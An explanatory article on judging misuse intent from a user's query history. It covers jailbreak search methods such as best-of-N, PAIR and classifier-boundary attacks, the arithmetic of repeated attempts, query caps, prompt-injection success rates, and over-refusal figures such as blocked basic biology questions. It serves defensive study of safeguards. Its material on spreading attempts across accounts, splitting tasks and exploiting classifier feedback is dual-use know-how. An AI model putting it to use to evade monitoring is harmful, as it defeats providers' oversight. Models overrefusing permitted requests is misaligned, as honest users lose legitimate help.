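# Judging intent from a user's history rather than from a single request

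## What can a user's history show that a single request cannot?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run large language models on their own servers. Every query, meaning a request and its response, passes through those servers, whether the user reaches the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API). The provider usually decides whether to answer based on the text of the request. Judging intent from history means also looking at what the same user, or connected users, asked before, how the model responded, and how fast the requests came.

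The method targets people looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A first attempt often fails, so the person varies the request and tries again. Such a series of attempts at one forbidden result is called an adversarial search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, names "persistent probing" as the main way the company expects people to seek dangerous biological and chemical help. OpenAI is less worried about a single bad answer because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

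### How a hosted model decides whether to answer

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, but like other learned responses, refusal fails on some inputs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, which matters a good deal if the attacker can try again.

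Providers use safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or responses and decide whether to block them. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI uses two tiers for Astra. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies which kind of threat, if any, the response would serve, and blocks high-risk responses. Microsoft, which resells models to businesses through its Azure cloud, also filters prompts and outputs in real time.

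Most of these checks are stateless, meaning they judge each query with no memory of earlier ones. In a chat application, a classifier may still read twenty earlier turns, because the application normally resends the whole conversation with every new message, making those turns part of the current input. Once the user opens a new conversation, those turns are no longer in the input. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as normal, with standard monitors treating conversations in isolation.

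### One question, two histories

The owner of a small website might ask "How can I tell whether a login page limits the number of password guesses?" to check the site's own protection. A student might ask the same question for a course, and someone about to guess a stranger's password might ask it too. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and bad purposes, which are hard to separate.

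A better classifier can't separate these three people, because they all typed the same sentence. The provider can only choose one policy for everyone who types it, and a strict policy turns away many honest people. Anthropic knowingly chose a strict policy in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to get the user switched to a less capable model.

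Now suppose the password question comes from an account that has sent forty other queries in the past hour, all asking how many passwords one can try on a particular bank's login page before it locks. The first asked outright, and later ones presented the same request as a scene in a novel, then as an exam question, then as an order from the bank's own staff. The model refused every one. The forty-first query drops the bank's name and asks the general question, word for word as the website owner would. The user may still have an innocent reason, such as being hired by the bank to test its login page, but is now unlikely to be a small website owner.

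In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Any holiday shopper might ask the fireworks question, and it becomes alarming only beside the other two. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that a request which looks "ordinary or ambiguous on its own" can mean something very different next to earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

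### Checks with a memory

The idea of having a safeguard keep a history of queries came from work on image classifiers, which label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. If the classifier runs on someone else's server, the attacker typically finds the right change by sending a long series of almost identical pictures and watching the label. Researchers had tried for years to detect altered pictures by examining each one on its own, mostly without success. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the series instead. Their detector stores each account's recent queries, compares every new query with them, and raises a flag when too many are too similar.

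*TwinGate* (2026), a proposed defence for language models, defines the distinction formally. It writes $q_t$ for the current query, the $t$-th to arrive, and $H_{t-1}$ for the set of all queries before it. A stateless check judges $q_t$ alone. A stateful check computes $F(q_t, H_{t-1})$, which is 1 if it intercepts the query and 0 if it lets the query pass. The same query can therefore pass after one history and be intercepted after another, which the password question seems to require.

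All of this assumes that someone can keep $H$. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the provider receives no queries and has no history to consult, which is why Chen and colleagues exclude that case. An attacker can also sometimes work out a successful input against a local model and send only the finished input to the hosted one, and Chen and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect this. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who runs a weak, unguarded model locally and uses the stronger hosted model only for pieces that look harmless. The provider's history therefore covers only what passed through its servers, which may be a small part of what the person tried.

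### Whose queries count as history

The narrowest scope is the current conversation, where the provider can see a request develop as the user raises a topic, meets a refusal, and rephrases. OpenAI reports that training ChatGPT to make better use of earlier turns improved its safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Some API traffic can't be grouped even into conversations. Astra's monitor for misbehaving agents, for instance, cannot link requests that lack a lasting conversation identifier.

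Monitoring all of an account's conversations (account-level monitoring) closes the most obvious gap, because opening a new chat no longer wipes the record. ChatGPT does this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In tests spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. As of May 2026, the summaries covered only those two areas. OpenAI uses account history more bluntly for cybersecurity, where Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

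However, a company that builds an app on an API may send the queries of thousands of customers through one account, so forty refusals on that account could come from one persistent user or from forty users who were each refused once. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user. Microsoft uses similar identifiers to give each end user an abuse score between 0 and 1.

The third scope is linked accounts, which the provider has some reason to connect, such as a shared payment card. Linking accounts lets the provider see a person who returns under a new name after a ban, or a group dividing up a job. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. The same announcement mentions stolen customer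 credentials, which create the opposite problem, because two people use one account and the thief's conduct goes onto the victim's record.

Finally, a provider can look at all its traffic at once. This is the widest form of batch-level monitoring, which searches for patterns across many queries, possibly from many accounts. *TwinGate* works at this scope, treating all incoming requests as a single stream without using identities. A provider could then notice slightly different versions of one peculiar request coming from hundreds of accounts with no visible connection. That would suggest a problem without showing who was behind it. The provider would also be comparing strangers, many of whom have good reasons for asking similar things. Widening the scope also means keeping more people's queries for longer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for the company's most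 capable models.

### Searching for a way through, and meaning harm

At any of these scopes, detection relies mostly on three signals. The first is a run of refusals. The second is near-duplicate queries, which differ only slightly in wording or form from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. The third is automated pace, meaning queries that arrive faster or more regularly than a person could type them. Simple rules can combine these signals. For example, Microsoft's healthcare chatbot service blocks a user after several problematic prompts in a short period, according to its *Abuse Monitoring* page.

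Each of these signals has an ordinary explanation. A biologist who tried Fable 5 in its first weeks would have had ordinary biology requests refused. Developers send many near-duplicate requests while adjusting a prompt, and any software built on an API sends requests at machine speed. The signals mean more in combination, particularly when the near-duplicates are rewordings of a request the model refused.

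Repeated jailbreak attempts show that a user is looking for a way past the safeguards, but not necessarily that the user intends harm. People tend to conflate the two. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring on Azure gives higher scores to "recurring conduct indicating intentionality (such as recurring jailbreak attempts)". Such attempts are intentional, since nobody rewords a refused request forty times by accident, but people want to get past safeguards for various reasons.

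Red-teamers, who attack a system to find weaknesses for its owner to fix, are the clearest example. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak Astra for OpenAI, and Anthropic ran a bounty programme for breaking its classifiers. The logs of such work should show many refusals and rewordings, with scripts sending many of the requests. On those three signals alone, a competent red-teamer should look just like a competent attacker, because both are doing the same thing. A student who gets a silly refusal on a biology question and tries five more phrasings is also doing this on a smaller scale.

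A user may also intend great harm without showing any sign of searching for a jailbreak. None of the questions reported from the Las Vegas case needed one, and someone who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests (decomposition) may never meet a refusal.

Evidence of harmful intent therefore has to come from other things, mainly what the person is trying to obtain and whether a legitimate role explains it. OpenAI's enforcement rules for Astra partly reflect this. They allow the company to act against dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes, and they count repeated attempts to get usable biological help that its policy prohibits. Repetition with a dangerous goal is a much better reason for suspicion than repetition alone, though a hired tester would show both.

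### Counting the errors

Any check that flags people or queries misses some adversarial cases and flags some legitimate ones. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases it flags.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra on single requests. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. At those rates, given 1,000 requests of each kind, it would fail to refuse 171 of the first kind and fail to allow 47 of the second.

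| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse | 829 | 171 | 1,000 |
| Benign requests | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is 82.9% (829 of 1,000) and the false positive rate is 4.7% (47 of 1,000). GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 66.2% and 1%, so the newer model catches more of the harmful requests but wrongly refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones. The equal split in the table is only for illustration. In real traffic, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false positive rate can still produce most of the flags.

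The false-positive rate also depends on whether one counts queries or users, and a stateful check is used to judge users. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary queries, and they add that practice may require a lower rate. If the errors were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 queries would have about a 63% chance of at least one false flag at the 0.1% rate. In the scheme Chen and colleagues describe, one flag is enough to cancel the account.

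## How much does an attacker gain from more attempts?

The arithmetic that gives an honest user a 63% chance of a false flag works for an attacker as well. Suppose that each attempt at one forbidden request succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. All $N$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

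$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses $p = 0.01$, which gives a chance of about 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 and 98% for 400. The safeguard is equally strong in all three of these cases, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

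As long as $N$ is far below $1/p$, the chance of success is roughly $Np$, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance. Once $N$ passes $1/p$, the attacker has probably succeeded already, and further attempts add less and less.

### Easy requests and hard ones

The formula applies to a single request, but tests usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which at least one attempt works. Some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half the requests in a test have $p = 0.01$ and the other half have $p = 0.00001$.

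| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% |

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the average success rate only from 32% to 55%, even though every request follows the formula exactly. By 1,000 attempts, almost all the requests in the easy half have succeeded, but very few in the hard half have. Someone who saw only the first row would calculate an average $p$ of about 0.5% and expect almost every request to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

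GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, but for the same reason, we can't infer from this how often an attacker would succeed within ten tries. If each try had an 8.5% chance of working on any prompt, ten tries would succeed at least once on 59% of prompts. If Astra always failed on the same 8.5% of prompts and never on the others, ten tries would do no better than one. The actual rate is presumably between these two, and only a test with repeated attempts can measure it.

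### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known test of this kind is in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which introduced the best-of-N attack. A program sends a request repeatedly with slight random changes, for example to the capitalisation, and stops at the first success or after N attempts. It needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't use refusals to guide later attempts.

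The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing models, and allowed up to 10,000 variations of each. A model graded the responses, and people reviewed every response it marked as harmful. The researchers counted a response as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete, though they describe most successes as comprehensive.

The human review was important because a grader's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applies the same formula to these mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless response in a thousand as harmful, a request that never produced a harmful response has a 63% chance of being counted as a successful jailbreak after 1,000 attempts.

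On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one plain request worked 0.6% of the time. The success rate was 41% with 100 variations and 78% with 10,000, so the first 100 attempts raised it more than the next 9,900 did. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 50% with 100 variations and 89% with 10,000. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of the 100-variation attack on GPT-4o at $9. Both models are long superseded, so the figures are now mainly useful for showing how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

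Results vary between attempts because the model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, and because the prompt changes. Most of the gain from repeated attempts seems to come from changing the prompt. To compare the two, the researchers sent each unaltered request 500 times. On the three text models they report, sending 500 varied versions instead gave a success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the model's own randomness, lowered the final success rates by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

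Prompts that had worked once usually failed when the researchers resent them. They got a harmful response only about 20% of the time across text, images and speech, and about 30% of the time for text alone. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering dependable patterns. An attacker who wants help with a second request would probably have to search again, which would leave a longer record for a provider to find.

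The experiment also supports the idea that some requests are easier and others harder. The requests that needed the most attempts on one model tended to need the most on others. Rank correlations between models were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### A formula for the whole curve

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fits the results for most models well:

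$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request and grows as success becomes rarer, so one can read it as the distance from complete success. The number $a$ sets that distance at the start, and $b$ sets how quickly further attempts reduce it.

The two Sonnet results are enough to estimate $a$ and $b$ roughly. Using natural logarithms, the distance is $-\log(0.41) \approx 0.89$ at 100 attempts and $-\log(0.78) \approx 0.25$ at 10,000. It shrinks by a factor of 3.59 while $N$ grows a hundredfold, so $100^b = 3.59$, which gives $b \approx 0.28$ and $a \approx 3.2$. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides the distance by about 1.9.

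On this curve, the attacker's success rate would have been about 18% with a cap of 10 attempts per request and about 62% with a cap of 1,000. These figures are illustrative, because the curve is drawn through two published points. It is certainly wrong at the low end, where it gives 4% for a single attempt, while the researchers measured 0.6% for a plain request. A varied first attempt might succeed more often than a plain one, but the researchers also left the first few points out of their own fits.

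Such a curve is useful for forecasting. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that turned out weakest, whereas a safety estimate should err toward overstating the risk.

### Does the power law hold?

A single request doesn't follow a power law, because its chance of surviving $N$ attempts, $(1-p)^N$, falls exponentially. The power law must come from averaging over requests of varying difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the values of $p$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. This distribution always leaves enough requests with $p$ close to zero to produce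 a power law in the share of requests that survive.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent isn't fixed. Biroli's model comes from physics and treats refusal as a barrier that a response has to cross. Each request has its own baseline barrier $\alpha$, whatever the variation. Each variation adds a random barrier $\eta$, and the temperature $T$ affects only this second part. A single response is then harmful with probability

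$$p = e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}$$

with a ceiling of 1. The attacker has two budgets, the number of variations $N$ and the number of responses $M$ to each one. A variation fails if all $M$ responses fail, and the attack fails if all $N$ variations do:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N,M) = \Big\langle 1-\big[\langle(1-p)^M\rangle_{\text{variations}}\big]^N\Big\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

The angle brackets stand for averages. With $M = 1$ this is the mixed example, except that difficulty varies smoothly instead of taking only two values. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of the susceptibility to variations, and the correlation between the two. Extremely hard requests are rarer under these assumptions than under a Beta distribution, so the failure rate falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate.

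In Biroli's measurements, the exponent of the failure rate rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Some of this rise is compatible with the power law of Hughes and colleagues, because they fitted it to $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ and not to the failure rate, $1-\mathrm{ASR}$. The two quantities are nearly equal when attacks have succeeded on most requests, but differ a lot when they have succeeded on few. If the Hughes curve were exactly right, the exponent of the failure rate would climb at first and then settle at $b$, but it showed no sign of levelling off, which is evidence against a power law.

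Biroli also offers an explanation for an earlier report that failures eventually start to fall exponentially. A benchmark has a limited number of requests, and after enough attempts only the hardest one is left, so the average failure rate falls exponentially at that request's rate. The same happens in the two-group example once only the hard half is left.

The data come from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all small by current standards, and one collection of harmful prompts. The main experiments used 400 of those prompts. Biroli fitted the statistical model on 100 variations and checked the prediction against a separate run of 10,000. On two language models, the predicted failure rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method.

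These results have serious limits, though. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a hosted model can't do, although the structure also held for changes to the text. The main automated judge marked far too many responses as unsafe. In a human audit on one model, only 14% of the responses it had marked as unsafe were harmful. The predictions still held with stricter labels, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the absolute rates.

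The dispute matters little for an attacker who makes between 100 and 10,000 attempts on Sonnet, because Hughes and colleagues measured that range directly. It matters more for anyone who extends the curve from a few thousand attempts to millions.

### When two attempts are really one

All these formulas assume that N attempts are N separate chances. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that part of their own experiment broke this assumption because it sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero, so the 100 responses were copies of a single attempt. They raised the temperature, reran everything, and now recommend that researchers count how many of the N responses differ.

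A classifier can produce the same effect. If it always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked prompt. Zhang and colleagues put a classifier in front of a small Llama model and made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. They got through on 13 requests with a fixed prompt, and on 57 when they varied the wording but kept the same general method.

They also compared that classifier with a defence that asks the model to judge each request as part of answering it. On a Gemma model, the self-judging defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so the classifier let through about twenty times as many. But over 100 attempts per request, 12 of the 100 requests got past the self-judging defence at least once and 10 got past the classifier. This is probably because the classifier kept passing the same few prompts and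 blocking the others, while the self-judging model's decision could change between attempts. With the temperature at zero, no requests got past the self-judging defence.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should screen requests with a separate call that always gives the same verdict on the same request. They tested only open models and didn't measure how many harmless requests such a screen would refuse. The attack's measured success also depends heavily on how success is defined. On the Llama model, the attack got through the self-judging defence on 67 requests, but only 24 of those produced specifics someone could use.

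### Jailbreak rates in 2026

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
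| Short automated search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The search revises its prompts in response to refusals, which best-of-N never does, so the difference between the rows isn't due only to more attempts. Most of the searches that worked did so within one or two revisions, and Franco found that further rounds added little. Fixed disguises, applied mechanically, rarely worked. Trying six on each request, or 46,956 attempts per model, produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5.

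The newest of the three models did worst, but Franco used a different attacking model against it, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. The requests range from child exploitation to financial advice, so these averages may be far from the rate for any one subject.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports cybersecurity tests run with all the safeguards on. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by taking harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 and using a weaker model for the crucial steps. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and extracted useful information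 on only two of the dual-use questions.

I expect $p$ to be very small for most of these tasks, but we can't establish that from the totals because the requests were for many different goals. Six thousand failures at one goal would be much stronger evidence about that goal than six thousand failures spread across fifty goals.

### Prompt injection is a separate problem

Many published figures broken down by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The user is then the victim, and their history may contain nothing suspicious. These figures show how an attacker's success changes with repeated attempts on recent models, but they are not jailbreak rates. Anthropic gives the following results for a Gray Swan benchmark, without Anthropic's special protections against injection.

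| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

At such low rates the growth is close to proportional, as the formula predicts for small $p$. Growth flattens at higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older figures for the success rate of strong attacks on that model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attack had been equally likely to work, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

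The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

Anthropic's September tests include an attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test it. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, and 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with protections on. It succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, compared with the roughly 39 expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 36. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers rarely know their target so well and because "repeated attempts increase the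 chance of detection".

Comparable numbers from other companies are hard to find. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported how injection success grew with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta did not report this growth.

A long run of failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that 6,000 failed injection attempts on one assistant do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Even for equally unsophisticated attacks, 6,000 failures are consistent with a $p$ as high as about 0.0005 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

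### What a cap on queries buys

Cost alone won't stop many attackers. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, an attempt with 200 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost about four cents, and 10,000 such attempts would cost about $416. A provider that wants attackers to make fewer attempts has to set a limit itself.

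The table shows the attacker's chance of success under different caps, assuming that $p$ stays constant.

| Chance per attempt | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A cap on attempts helps a lot when it is well below $1/p$, but hardly at all when it is above. To hold an attacker to a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the provider could allow 51 attempts at $p = 0.001$ but only five at $p = 0.01$. A classifier that makes success ten times rarer therefore lets the provider raise the cap roughly tenfold for the same risk.

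$p$ depends on the attacker's method as well as on the safeguard. When Hughes and colleagues combined best-of-N with another published technique, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. Feng and colleagues found cases where success rates were already high after 20 to 50 attempts. A cap of 100 attempts would do little in either case, and almost nothing to prevent the early successes in Franco's tests.

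A cap on attempts must also hold over time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, a limit of 100 attempts gives the attacker a 9.5% chance of success, but if the limit resets every day, the chance rises to 95% after a month. If the limit applies per account, ten accounts give the attacker as many attempts in one day as one account gives in ten days.

Detection works like a cap of uncertain size on the number of attempts. If each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the attacker gets about 100 attempts on average. At $p = 0.001$, the attacker succeeds before being banned about 9% of the time, almost the same as under a fixed cap of 100. The advantage of detection is that the provider can base bans on suspicious queries, whereas a fixed cap counts every query.

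Query caps low enough to stop a determined attacker would also block much honest use. If a company's app sends 5,000 harmless queries a day through one account, a daily cap of 1,000 would block 4,000 of them, and the provider would lose a good customer. An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability $p = 0.001$ would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once a day under that cap.

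Counting only flagged queries is much better, but it doesn't remove the problem. At the 0.1% false positive rate that Chen and colleagues chose for their detector, the app would collect about five false flags a day. It would use up an allowance of 50 flags in ten days, while an attacker whose every attempt raised a flag would use it up in 50 attempts.

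## What traces do iterative and automated attacks leave?

How quickly an attacker uses up an allowance of flags depends on how many failed attempts the attack needs, which depends a good deal on whether the attacker learns from them. A best-of-N attacker varies the request at random and learns nothing from failures, so the order of the attempts in a provider's log gives no information about how the attack worked.

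In an iterative attack, each response shapes the next attempt. The user who asked about a particular bank's login page, was refused forty times and then dropped the bank's name was doing this by hand. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced an automated version, PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts meant to jailbreak another and refines them based on the other model's responses.

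The PAIR attack could succeed within twenty queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as more than a 250-fold improvement on GCG, an earlier attack that needed access to a model's internals. PAIR worked on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro but struggled against Llama 2 and the first two generations of Claude. These models are now obsolete, but short searches still worked in Franco's 2026 tests, where most successful searches needed only one or two revisions.

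A best-of-N attack leaves hundreds or thousands of near-duplicate prompts, most of them refused, while PAIR leaves perhaps twenty prompts that share a goal but may have few words in common. A rule that counts refusals would probably flag best-of-N long before it flagged PAIR.

### How much a refusal gives away

Someone who is guessing a four-digit PIN and hears only "wrong" needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If the answer is "too high" or "too low", 14 guesses are always enough, because each answer rules out far more possibilities.

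When a model itself refuses, it usually adds a sentence or two of explanation, which may hint at what was wrong with the request. A safeguard classifier typically reveals only whether it blocked the query. Such a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. If an attempt gets through with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

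bits. For $p = 0.001$ this is about 0.011 bits, because the attacker already expected the block. It would take nearly 90 such answers to add up to one bit. An attacker who faces a strong classifier and sees nothing but its verdicts therefore needs a great many queries.

A provider could make the model's own refusals less informative too, but that would hurt honest users. A biologist whose harmless question gets a bare "no" can't tell whether to rephrase it, complain or use another tool.

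### From one query to 800,000

An attacker who copies a jailbreak that already works needs little effort and only one query. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 existing jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. A program could apply each one by filling in a fixed template, without a language model to write the prompt.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a sense of how long ready-made attacks stay useful. Davies leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but took over seven hours to break a model released six months later. Even within a single model, the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those for other harmful categories took about ten minutes. Old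 jailbreaks presumably last longest on subjects where developers have invested least in safeguards.

Best-of-N falls in the middle of the range, at hundreds to thousands of queries. Automated attacks on the classifiers that guard against biological misuse are at the high end. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that one such attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's classifier system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to defeat the classifier that screened inputs to GPT-5. The only information the attack got from each query was whether the classifier had flagged it.

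AISI then tried the finished jailbreaks on biological questions that the search had not used, and graded the answers for specific technical details. The average score rose from zero without the attack to 25.5% on the Anthropic system, or 68% with some basic extra prompting, and to 75.6% on GPT-5. The jailbreaks were therefore universal, meaning they worked across a range of harmful questions. The tests date from November 2025, and both companies have since developed defences against this attack.

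These searches cost a twentieth of a cent per query or less, so skill is a bigger obstacle than money. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The number of queries is also hard to hide, since a person typing one a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to send 660,000.

Human searches for jailbreaks can also be large. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking a version of Constitutional Classifiers, participants spent about 3,700 hours trying, over more than 300,000 chat interactions, and found one fully universal jailbreak.

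### Why the expensive searches stand out

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that their attack caused "a large number of flags", though they don't give a count. They ran it on accounts exempt from bans, and expect the flags would get ordinary accounts banned on a range of systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's system that refuses 0.05% of real customer traffic. At that rate, 660,000 ordinary queries would produce about 330 refusals. If a classifier blocked even a tenth of the attack's 660,000 queries, the record would contain 66,000 refusals.

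Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone can stop such an attack, and they recommend adding batch-level monitoring. Some stateless measures may still slow the search. Anthropic's preliminary analysis, which the paper summarises, found that randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may help, even if each is vulnerable on its own. This conflicts with the advice of Zhang and colleagues, who want a screen that always gives the same verdict on the same request. If verdicts vary, an attacker gets extra chances by resending a prompt, but consistent verdicts give cleaner information to an attacker who learns from each answer. Which problem matters more depends on the attacker. Davies and colleagues did not test classifiers with a lot of randomness.

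We can easily calculate how an attack's length affects its visibility if we assume that each query has the same small, independent chance of exposing the attacker.

| Attack | Queries | Exposed, at 0.01% per query | Exposed, at 1% per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made jailbreak | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| PAIR | 20 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Best-of-N | 1,000 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| AISI's search against Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

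Even a very poor detector should catch the longest search if it can connect the queries, but a fairly good one will still usually miss a ready-made jailbreak. The first row overstates how well a history-based check would do, because a user whose first query succeeds has no earlier failures to find. Such a check would therefore catch almost none of these users.

Forcing attackers into long searches is therefore valuable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, describes such a strategy. The company doesn't expect to prevent all jailbreaks, so it tries to make universal ones "very expensive to produce" and monitors traffic to shut down those that succeed.

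The weakness of looking for repeated attempts is that only the first person to find a jailbreak has to make them. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it in one query. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this with a separate score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

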